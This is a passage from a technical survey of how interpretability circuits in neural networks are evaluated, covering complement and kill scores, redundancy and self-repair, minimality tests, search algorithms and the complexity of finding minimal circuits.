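Marks and colleagues apply their normalized faithfulness formula to the complement:

complement faithfulness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

M \ C is the full model with the circuit C ablated. Its score is 0 if the behaviour is gone and 1 if removing the circuit made no difference. Marks and colleagues call this score completeness, as does *RelP* (2025), which presents another method for finding circuits. The name is confusing, since the ideal completeness score is 0.

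*Slaying the Hydra* measures what the model loses instead, and calls the score "kill":

kill = (F(M) − F(M \ C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If both scores use the same ablation, kill is 1 minus the complement faithfulness. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 1 without the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, the complement faithfulness is 0.25 and kill is 0.75.

Yu and colleagues measure the complement's accuracy on the task and call this functional completeness. The ideal is chance accuracy, and their method DiscoGP trains for it directly by including in its loss the cross-entropy between the complement's output and a uniform distribution over the possible answers. The search therefore favours circuits whose removal leaves the model assigning similar probabilities to each answer.

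Chen and colleagues write the test as a divergence, D(G \ C || G), where G is the full model. They measure it with KL divergence and the change in accuracy, and a larger value is better. KL divergence has no natural maximum, and it rises with any damage to the output, including damage unrelated to the task.

### Most circuits pass

Destroying a behaviour can take far fewer components than reproducing it. In Marks and colleagues' experiments on subject–verb agreement, ablating only a few sparse autoencoder features eliminated the model's performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Reproducing most of the performance required many more features, though still fewer than 100. In Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, although the circuits that could do the task alone were often large.

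Removing a circuit does little to separate good circuits from bad ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 word-copying circuits in turn, and accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Yet the circuits for the smallest model averaged only 42% accuracy when they ran alone.

Yu and colleagues' results on IOI are similar. Their ACDC circuit fails at the task in isolation, but its complement scores 50.6%, compared with 57.5% for the complement of DiscoGP's edge-only circuit, which gets every prompt right. The circuit that can't do the task therefore does slightly better on the necessity test. All five methods they compared left complements with 49% to 58% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

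Accuracy below chance is harder to interpret. On syntactic agreement, where the model chooses between forms such as "themselves" and "herself", the complement of DiscoGP's edge-only circuit is right 21% of the time, while a model with no information about the answer should score about 50%. The complement may still be detecting the right form and then choosing the other one, or it may have a fixed preference for forms that are usually wrong in this dataset.

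Several different circuits can also pass on the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports ten circuits for an agreement task that share only 43 edges. Their accuracies range from 86% to 100%, and their completeness scores from 41% to 56%. If those scores are the model's accuracy with the circuit removed, as in Yu and colleagues' work, removing any of the ten leaves the model close to chance.

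Wu and Barez ran the test on circuits for single questions, using their NDF score. The score measures closeness to the full model on a scale from 0 to 1. The complements scored low for every discovery method. On the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the scores levelled off at about 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0, and so did those of randomly chosen circuits.

Wu and Barez attribute this floor to the task's design. The corrupted prompt keeps the answer options and replaces only the question, so both prompts lead the model to favour some options over others. As a result, on a few questions, even a broken circuit matches the full model's output more closely than the corrupted prompt does. NDF can't go below 0, so no negative scores offset these chance matches in the average. A complement score of 0.15 on MMLU is therefore not evidence that part of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.

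NDF is also 0 when removing a group of heads doubles the behaviour, so heads that work against the right answer could look necessary for it. Complement faithfulness would be 2 in that case rather than 0.

### Any two of three

The removal test is the case of Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion in which the knockout K is the whole circuit C. Their incompleteness score is then |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, the absolute value of the numerator of complement faithfulness.

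This case detects a simple duplicate, such as the two identical subcircuits in Wang and colleagues' toy model, but it can miss partial redundancy. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three components A, B and C, and a researcher proposes the circuit {A, B}.

| What runs | Components left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | A, B, C | Present |
| Circuit alone | A, B | Present |
| Model without the circuit | C | Absent |
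| Circuit without A | B | Absent |
| Model without A | B, C | Present |

The circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score, and removing it destroys the behaviour, so kill is also 1. But when A is knocked out, the circuit fails while the model still produces the behaviour using B and C. The incompleteness score for K = {A} is therefore 1, the worst possible here. Someone who took {A, B} as the full explanation would wrongly predict that disabling A stops the behaviour.

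### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues analyse redundancy by treating the edges into a node as inputs to a logic gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They illustrate this with a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads feed a single node. Each head sends 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second sends 1.5. The total is x, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0.

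| Gate | Node's output | Both heads on | One off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

When two heads feed a gate, noising starts with both on and turns one off, so it misses the inputs to OR gates. Denoising starts with both off and turns one on, so it misses the inputs to AND gates. Both methods find the inputs to ADDER gates.

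ACDC still recovers one of the two inputs to the type of gate that a search would otherwise miss, and EAP recovers neither, as in the toy model with two subcircuits. Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, also recovers one input, and its starting values determine which one.

The gates also explain why a circuit can be necessary without being sufficient. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate, because cutting one input disables an AND gate. That input can't operate the gate alone. This may partly explain why removing 20 edges stops the animacy behaviour while many more are needed to produce it.

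To tell the gate types apart in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues ran each search with both noising and denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The two circuits must be about equal in size, since a much larger noising circuit would contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include. As a check, they removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing the second edge added little damage for AND gates and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage.

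They then tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, found by combining both directions, on IOI, Greater-Than and syntactic agreement. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were also clearly more faithful for EAP, but faithfulness hardly changed for the other two methods.

Combining the directions also made the circuits more consistent. Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. The table shows how much lower the average count was for the combined circuits on IOI.

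| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the OR gates, because a search that keeps every input no longer has to pick one arbitrarily. That fits the small numbers for EAP, which never picked one. But Edge Pruning's combined circuit comes from averaging two separately trained sets of edge scores, and averaging two noisy estimates would reduce disagreement even in a model with no OR gates.

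The two-of-three example also shows a limit of this approach. If A, B and C feed one node, turning off any one of them has no effect because the other two are enough, and turning on any one has no effect because one is too few. A method such as EAP that scores each edge separately would miss all three in both directions, so combining the directions wouldn't help.

### Self-repair

Backups lower the score of the components they replace. In the IOI circuit, removing the three name movers barely reduces the model's performance, so a removal test would rate them as nearly unnecessary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the name movers and their eight documented backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups' response protects the model. When the name movers were ablated but the backups were frozen at their normal outputs, the logit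 difference fell by a further 0.57.

This compensation is known as self-repair, or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B is knocked out, another increases its effect. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as the cause, can't be the general explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response to ablation is always there and that ablation merely reveals it. In the usual picture, a dormant component switches on when another fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

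The researchers then set the core to different values between its activation on the original statement and its activation on the paired one. They call the setting a dose, λ. It is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the value from the opposite statement. For a downstream component r, they measured the contribution E to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The paper calls a component a counterweight if its slope γ_r is negative, meaning that it contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending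 on the model.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups' response grew gradually as more name movers were removed, which provides some independent support for this account. If the account is right, it weakens the argument for leaving backups out of a circuit on the grounds that they are inactive in normal runs. It would also mean that the amount of self-repair depends on the ablation method, because zeros, means and resampled values correspond to different doses.

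The evidence beyond IOI comes from one task, and the response levels off at doses beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues also note that the intermediate doses show a smooth response but don't rule out a gentle curve.

### Holding other components fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* offers a way to measure a component's effect without the compensation. The researchers corrupt a set of components and hold some downstream components at their clean values. They call the fixed components witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. In the two-rock example, removing the rock that arrives first saves the bottle if we hold fixed the fact that the second never hit it.

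For a set of components S and witnesses W, the effect on the clean prompt is

Y(S clean, W clean) − Y(S corrupted, W clean)

where Y is the logit difference. Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over many choices of W.

In the IOI circuit, using witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers and the backups. Without witnesses, the backups have an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so a search that ranks components by their effect would put the backups first. With witnesses, the name movers have an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

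The same paper builds a discovery method, JuntaLearner, around this idea. It learns how likely each attention head is to belong in the circuit by sampling sets of heads and measuring how much of the behaviour is lost when each set is removed. The sets start large, so that one set can include both a component and its backup, and then shrink.

Training on sampled, shrinking sets improved faithfulness and kill in all three models tested, compared with training on one head at a time. Holding all the eligible witnesses fixed lowered both scores in all three. The drop in kill makes sense because the test lets the rest of the model respond normally. Holding witnesses fixed makes a name mover's score reflect what it does in an ordinary run, but removing it achieves little if the backups remain. The ranking that best describes the normal mechanism may therefore differ from the one that best predicts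 which removals will work.

### Breaking shared machinery

Removing a component can also destroy performance on a task simply because many tasks depend on that component. *Slaying the Hydra* found that corrupting only the first-layer MLP in GPT-2 small wipes out performance on every task tested, which makes that one node a perfect circuit for each task by the removal test. The paper therefore excludes MLPs from its removal tests, but attention heads can serve many tasks too.

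Their "net" score subtracts the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks j of max(0, kill_j)

Each kill_j measures how much removing the same circuit affects task j, normalized by that task's own baselines. The cap at 1 gives a circuit no extra credit if its removal pushes the model below its fully ablated level. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting damage to another. A circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.5 on the others has a net score of 0.4. The first-layer MLP would score about 0. A negative score means the removal hurts other tasks more than the target.

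The comparison of methods covers five tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences and the box task) in three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The table shows each method's average over the 15 combinations of model and task, and its lowest net score. Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits. "Signed" methods rank heads by how much they help the task, and the others rank them by the absolute size of their effect.

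| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Activation patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Activation patching | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| EAP-IG | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
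| EAP | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.11 |

Signed EAP-IG on Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest case of a misleading kill score. Its kill score matches those of the best methods on four of the five tasks, but its net score is negative on three. It tends to choose the same heads whatever the task, and its circuits for different tasks have an average overlap (IoU) of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for activation patching.

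MAttr, short for Matryoshka Attribution, has the highest worst-case faithfulness of any method, at 0.42, and beats JuntaLearner's standard setting on faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations. But JuntaLearner does better on kill in 12 and on net in 13. The researchers attribute this to a difference in training. MAttr learns by corrupting everything outside the circuit, which is how faithfulness is tested, while JuntaLearner learns by corrupting the circuit itself, which is how kill is tested.

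JuntaLearner's small lead over signed activation patching is weak evidence that it finds better circuits, because the researchers tried hundreds of configurations and chose one for each model by its median score on these same five tasks.

The net score also depends on which other tasks are in the comparison, and it can be low even for a correct circuit. The IOI circuit contains induction heads, which models also use to continue repeated sequences. Removing the correct IOI circuit should therefore damage the repeated-sequence task and lower the net score if that task is in the comparison. A low net score matters most to someone who wants to disable one behaviour and leave the others alone. For someone who wants to explain the behaviour, it may only mean that the model also uses parts of the circuit for other tasks.

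## Minimality and redundant components

The whole model would pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and necessity, because it matches its own behaviour under any knockout and removing all of it destroys the behaviour. The minimality criterion rules it out as an explanation, because a minimal circuit contains no component that one could drop without loss. Minimality is harder to test than it sounds, because components can back each other up or cancel each other out.

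### Knocking out the backups first

The simplest test is to ablate one component at a time and check whether the circuit's performance changes. This fails when the circuit contains backups. If a circuit includes both C1 and C2, the interchangeable subcircuits in Wang and colleagues' toy model, removing any single node changes nothing. Every node would therefore appear redundant, even though removing them all would destroy the behaviour.

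Wang and colleagues therefore knock out a set of other components, K, before testing a component v. A circuit C is minimal if, for every v in C, some K drawn from the rest of the circuit gives a high minimality score:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

(The paper's main text misprints this formula, but a figure caption gives it correctly.) A node v in C1 can be tested with K = C2. The circuit without K still does the task using C1, and removing v as well breaks it, so v passes. If the minimality test didn't remove K first, it would reject the backups that the completeness test requires.

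All 26 heads of the IOI circuit pass, each scoring at least 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The table shows some of them. "Before" is the circuit's logit difference with K removed, and "after" is its logit difference with both K and the head removed.

| Head | Group | K | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
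| 5.5 | Induction | The other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

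Eleven heads score below 10%, and the five that score below 5% are all backup heads. For most heads, K is the rest of the head's own class. When that gave a low score, Wang and colleagues chose a different K, such as the two negative name movers for induction heads 5.8 and 5.9.

### What a 1% bar shows

A threshold this low excludes little besides heads that do nothing. The two weakest heads, 9.0 and 11.9, each change the logit difference by 0.04, after the knockout has reduced it to 0.45. Wang and colleagues give no error estimates for these values. The row for head 9.9 also implies that the intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62, while the paper's faithfulness result implies 3.10, a discrepancy twelve times the smallest minimality score. The discrepancy may come from a different sample of prompts, and the two values in each row are probably more comparable with each other. Even so,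 an effect of 0.04 is weak evidence that a head belongs in the circuit.

The free choice of K makes the test easier to pass, because each head has 2^25 (about 34 million) possible sets K and only one has to give a high enough score. Some heads outside the circuit might also pass if someone added them and searched for a suitable K. Wang and colleagues don't report checking this, though later statistical tests compare components with randomly chosen ones instead of using a fixed threshold.

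A head can also pass even if it hurts the circuit's performance. Removing head 9.6 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the head passes because the score doesn't depend on the sign of the change. Ignoring the sign is reasonable if the circuit is meant to copy the model, including its harmful heads, but 9.6 is supposed to be one of the three heads that write the correct name.

It also doesn't mean that the circuit needs that particular head. Wang and colleagues say the exact choice of backup heads has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

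In uit de Bos and Arcuschin's toy example with backups, all eight possible circuits made from A, B1 and its backup B2 are minimal, from the empty circuit to the one with all three nodes. The minimality test therefore gives no reason to prefer {A, B1} to the circuit that also includes B2.

### A useless pair that passes

Testing nodes one at a time can also miss a group that is useless as a whole. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin show this with a model in which node A does the task by itself. Two other nodes output +1 and −1 whatever the input, and the output node adds all three values. Ablated nodes output zero, and F is 1 if the sum is right and 0 otherwise.

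| Circuit | Sum | F | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A | A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A, −1 | A − 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A, +1 | A + 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| +1 or −1 alone | 1 or −1 | 0 | No | No |

Removing only the +1 node from the full model leaves A − 1, which is wrong, so the node passes the minimality test. The −1 node passes for the same reason. But removing both nodes leaves A, which is correct. The full model is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is the circuit {A}, which is a third of its size. The circuit {A, −1} is also minimal, even though removing the −1 node would correct its output.

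Uit de Bos and Arcuschin conclude that the test should cover every subset of the circuit instead of every node. That would solve the problem here, because the pair makes no difference to F, which stays at 1 when A is present and at 0 when K = {A}. But testing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit this way would mean covering 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion, ways to choose a group to test and a separate set K.

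The example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation or resampling would leave a constant node's output unchanged, so the +1 and −1 nodes would each correctly fail the test. But a pair whose outputs vary can cause the same problem under mean ablation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network with inputs x between 0 and 1 and three nodes, v1 = ReLU(x), v2 = ReLU(x) and v3 = x. The output is v1 − v2 + v3, which equals x. Setting v2 to zero gives 2x, and setting it to its mean m gives 2x − m, so the output is wrong for nearly every input either way. Removing both v1 and v2 leaves the output equal to x.

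Something similar happens in the IOI circuit. Each of its 26 heads passes the minimality test, but removing 13 of them at once gives the naive circuit, whose faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for all 26 heads. The naive circuit is much less complete, but half of the heads are unnecessary for someone who only wants a small circuit that matches the model's average performance. Testing the heads one by one doesn't reveal this.

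### Splitting and merging nodes

The verdict also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, even when the computation is identical. Suppose we merge the +1 and −1 nodes of the toy model into a single node O, which always outputs 0. Removing O changes nothing, whatever K is, so the full model {A, O} is not minimal. If we split O back into its two parts, each part passes the minimality test and the full model becomes minimal.

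A circuit that fails a minimality test on a coarse graph can pass it on a finer one, even though the finer graph gives more chances to find something removable. The unnecessary parts are still there, but the test no longer finds them because they can only be removed together. This could matter in practice, since researchers analyse the same transformer as heads, as heads at particular token positions, or as edges.

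Uit de Bos and Arcuschin give a second variation in which a node Σ adds +1 and −1 before passing the result to the output. They argue that Σ has a low minimality score because removing it removes the whole useless pair. This is true when K is empty. But if K is the +1 node, knocking it out makes the circuit output A − 1, which is wrong. Removing Σ then corrects the output, so Σ passes under Wang and colleagues' formula. A component can therefore pass only because some knockout makes it a source of errors.

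### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues start from a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence from the full model is below a threshold. They then define four kinds of minimal faithful circuit, from weakest to strongest.

- **Quasi-minimal:** there is at least one component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
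- **Subset-minimal:** no smaller circuit contained in it is faithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

They illustrate these with a network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2. It combines six nodes by XOR (⊕), in which two identical values cancel. The nodes are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = 0. The network outputs x2, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for every input.

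| Circuit | Strongest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| v1 to v6 | Quasi-minimal | Removing v1 breaks it, but removing v6 doesn't |
| v1, v2, v3 | Locally minimal | Every single removal breaks it, but v2 and v3 can go together |
| v2, v4 | Subset-minimal | Neither node works alone |
| v1 | Cardinally minimal | One node is enough |

(Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output.)

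The circuit {v2, v4} has no unnecessary part, yet it is twice as large as the smallest circuit and shares no node with it. So even subset-minimality doesn't identify a unique circuit.

Wang and colleagues' criterion doesn't fit exactly on this scale. Local minimality tests each removal with K empty, so a circuit that contains a working backup fails. It also requires the removal to push the circuit over the faithfulness threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues accept any change of 1% or more. A researcher who wants backups in the circuit would have to build completeness into the yes-or-no test and then look for the smallest circuit that passes.

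### Greedy removal and binary search

Greedy removal starts with the full model and removes components one at a time in a fixed order, often from the last layer to the first. After each removal, it tests whether what remains is faithful and puts the component back if it isn't. ACDC works in much this way. The search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit, but the final circuit may still contain components that became removable only after the search had tested them.

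An exhaustive version repeats the pass until nothing more comes out. By then every single removal must fail, so the result is locally minimal.

Binary search removes components in blocks. It needs a full model that is faithful and an empty circuit that isn't. It starts by removing the first half of the ordered list. If the rest is faithful, it tries removing more, and if not, less, halving the range each time. It stops when it finds a point where removing the first n components leaves a faithful circuit but removing the first n + 1 does not. The circuit left after removing n components is quasi-minimal because also removing component n + 1 makes it unfaithful, but the search doesn't show whether the components after that one are needed.

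| Method | Guarantee | Tests for n components | Tests for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 15 |
| Greedy, one pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 32,491 |
| Greedy, repeated | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 528 million |

On the XOR network, with the nodes in order from v1 to v6, binary search first tries removing v1, v2 and v3, then only v1. Both removals fail, so it returns the whole network. Greedy removal tests all six nodes, drops only v6, and returns the other five. Repeating the pass changes nothing. The result is locally minimal but five times as large as the smallest circuit.

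### When greedy removal does better

A single pass of greedy removal gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The guarantee is much weaker without monotonicity.

To prove this, suppose that the pass ends with circuit C, and that some smaller circuit C′ inside C is also faithful. Pick a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tested removing c, the remaining circuit still contained all of C′. By monotonicity, that circuit was faithful, so the algorithm would have removed c. But c is in C, which is a contradiction.

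Ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic. In the toy model, {A} is faithful but {A, +1} isn't. The same happens in a real circuit, the IOI circuit, if a circuit counts as faithful when its gap is below 0.2. The naive circuit passes, but adding the other 13 heads makes it fail. Any score that measures closeness to the full model can behave like this, because adding a component may move the circuit past the target or away from it.

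Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making the faithfulness test much stricter. The circuit must stay within a tolerance of the model for every input in a continuous region, whatever activations the complement takes from a second region that contains the first. A component moved from the complement into the circuit computes its own value instead of taking the worst one available. The test already allowed that value, so the worst case can't get worse.

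This argument also requires that a single input in the region could produce any mixture of activations taken partly from one input and partly from another. That is a strong assumption about a real network, where such mixtures may never occur in a normal run.

Monotonicity also allows a search for the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. A circuit that contained none would be a subset of the unfaithful model left after removing that set, and under monotonicity every subset of an unfaithful circuit is also unfaithful. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of components that includes a member of each blocking set, called a minimum hitting set.

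The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and computes a minimum hitting set at each stage. If that set is faithful, it is the smallest faithful circuit. If it isn't, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, because any faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of the same blocking sets.

Two components that back each other up form a blocking set only together. The smallest, or cardinally minimal, circuit needs only one of them, so it will usually fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

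### Sizes and times in small networks

Hadad and colleagues tested greedy removal on four small vision networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. For the three classifiers, a circuit is faithful if its logit for the correct class is within a set tolerance of the full network's.

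One version of the search checked this on sample images, while the other used a neural network verifier to prove it for all small perturbations of those images. The researchers also ran the verifier on the first version's circuits, and "robust" is the share of circuits that passed.

| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
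| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sampled version took about 0.3 seconds or less per circuit. Its circuits are slightly smaller because they have to meet a weaker requirement, and most of them fail when the image changes a little. So a smaller circuit isn't necessarily better unless both circuits passed the same faithfulness test.

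Tolerance affects circuit size even more. With zero ablation and a tolerance of 2.0 logits, the sampled search keeps about 16 of the CIFAR-10 network's 72 filters. In a separate experiment with a tolerance of 0.1, it keeps about 65. The size of a minimal circuit for recognizing an image therefore depends on the tolerance chosen.

Hadad and colleagues compared the grades of minimality by searching for circuits for 50 individual MNIST images, using the stricter test designed to be monotonic. Binary search was the fastest method but found the largest circuits. Greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones. The hitting-set method was the slowest, needing thousands of verifier queries per image even when limited to blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound on size, which proves that they were as small as possible.

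That is encouraging for greedy removal, but the setting is very different from ordinary circuit discovery. The complement's activations came from nearly identical versions of the same image, with each pixel changed by at most 0.012, so the rest of the network still carried most of the information about the digit. In one run, the empty circuit passed the test, and the researchers excluded it. The networks have at most 72 components, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

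### Why no efficient method finds the smallest circuit

There are theoretical reasons to expect that the strongest guarantees won't scale. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as components. One task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons, for a given u, that gives the same output as the network on one given input. This is a weak requirement, because the circuit has to work on only that input.

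Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some circuit problems are harder still, at the next level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ).

Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the smallest circuit easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard relative to features such as depth, which means that the explosive growth in running time almost certainly can't be confined to those features. Many of the problems are also hard to approximate, whether to within a fixed number of neurons or to within any chosen percentage, and hard to solve even with algorithms that are only probably right.

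Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, since binary search finds them quickly. Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced the idea, argue that these circuits are still useful because each has a known neuron whose ablation is certain to break the circuit. But ablating that neuron may not break the full model, which can have other ways to produce the behaviour.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every network (assuming the usual conjectures), but the smallest IOI circuit in GPT-2 small could still be easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that we know too little about which networks are easy. When a paper calls a circuit the smallest, it is safer to read this as the smallest that its method found.

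### Fixed thresholds and edge counts

Recent papers use simpler tests. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) study a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads a table of numbers and writes a formula that fits them. They look for circuits that produce particular operators, such as "sin" or "log", and call a circuit minimal if removing any one component leaves the circuit's performance at least 0.1 below the full model's.

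This test compares the reduced circuit with the full model, not with the intact circuit. Suppose the model's accuracy is 1.00 and the circuit's is 0.91. A component whose removal lowers the circuit's accuracy to 0.90 then counts as necessary, even though it contributes only 0.01. Since a faithful circuit must be within 0.1 of the model, this test is essentially local minimality and has the same weakness. A search that prunes until it reaches the threshold will leave many components that look essential only because the circuit is already so close to the threshold.

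van Breda and Acar find their circuits with an evolutionary search called PATCHES, which minimizes

|C| + 100 × (shortfall below the performance threshold)

One extra component therefore adds the same penalty as falling 0.01 short. They leave minimality out of their results table because they think the search enforces it. The penalty doesn't guarantee minimality, but they also try removing components one at a time afterwards, and rarely find any they can drop. This is decent evidence of local minimality, but little evidence about whether groups of components could be removed together.

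Van Breda and Acar's comparison with ordinary greedy removal suggests that the grouping and order of removals matter. Greedy removal generally produced larger circuits, and two of those failed on new equations where the PATCHES circuits passed. They attribute the larger size to early decisions that the greedy search can't undo.

Even the PATCHES circuits contain 40–78% of the model's components, and their size depends heavily on the set-up. The circuit for "log" has 47 components when the search uses mean ablation and logits, and 84 when it uses resampling and accuracy. When the search uses logits, the circuit has 47 components with either mean ablation or resampling.

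Many papers on language models report the number of edges instead of testing individual components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* treats discovery as an optimization problem whose solution is a sparse subgraph. Methods are commonly compared by how many edges they need to reach a given faithfulness. This is practical, and a circuit with 400 edges is easier to study than one with 6,000. Plotting faithfulness against size also avoids the need to choose a single threshold.

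An edge count doesn't show whether the circuit needs its edges. A researcher who keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring edges has chosen the size in advance, and half of those edges could be superfluous. The count also depends on how the graph is drawn, since treating a head's query, key and value as separate receivers creates more edges without changing the model. Low counts also favour circuits that leave out backups and harmful components. ACDC's 402-edge IOI circuit, for example, reproduced far fewer of the model's errors than EAP-IG's much larger one.

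Checking a circuit for unneeded edges often takes little compute. For the 402-edge circuit, removing each edge once takes 402 evaluations, far fewer than ACDC needs to search the full model. This check would still miss pairs of edges whose effects cancel. Removing whole classes of components, which is how the naive IOI circuit differs from the full one, would catch some of those pairs.

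## Statistical tests and random baselines

The IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's. That number alone doesn't show whether the circuit is good, so it helps to know how often a randomly chosen circuit would do as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison and strict versions of the usual criteria into five statistical tests.

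A statistical test starts from a claim called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise they retain it, which only means the data don't rule it out.

The null hypothesis in the three strict tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless there is evidence against it. The two looser tests instead use the null hypothesis that the circuit is not much better than a random one, so passing them requires evidence in the circuit's favour.

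### Equivalence and independence

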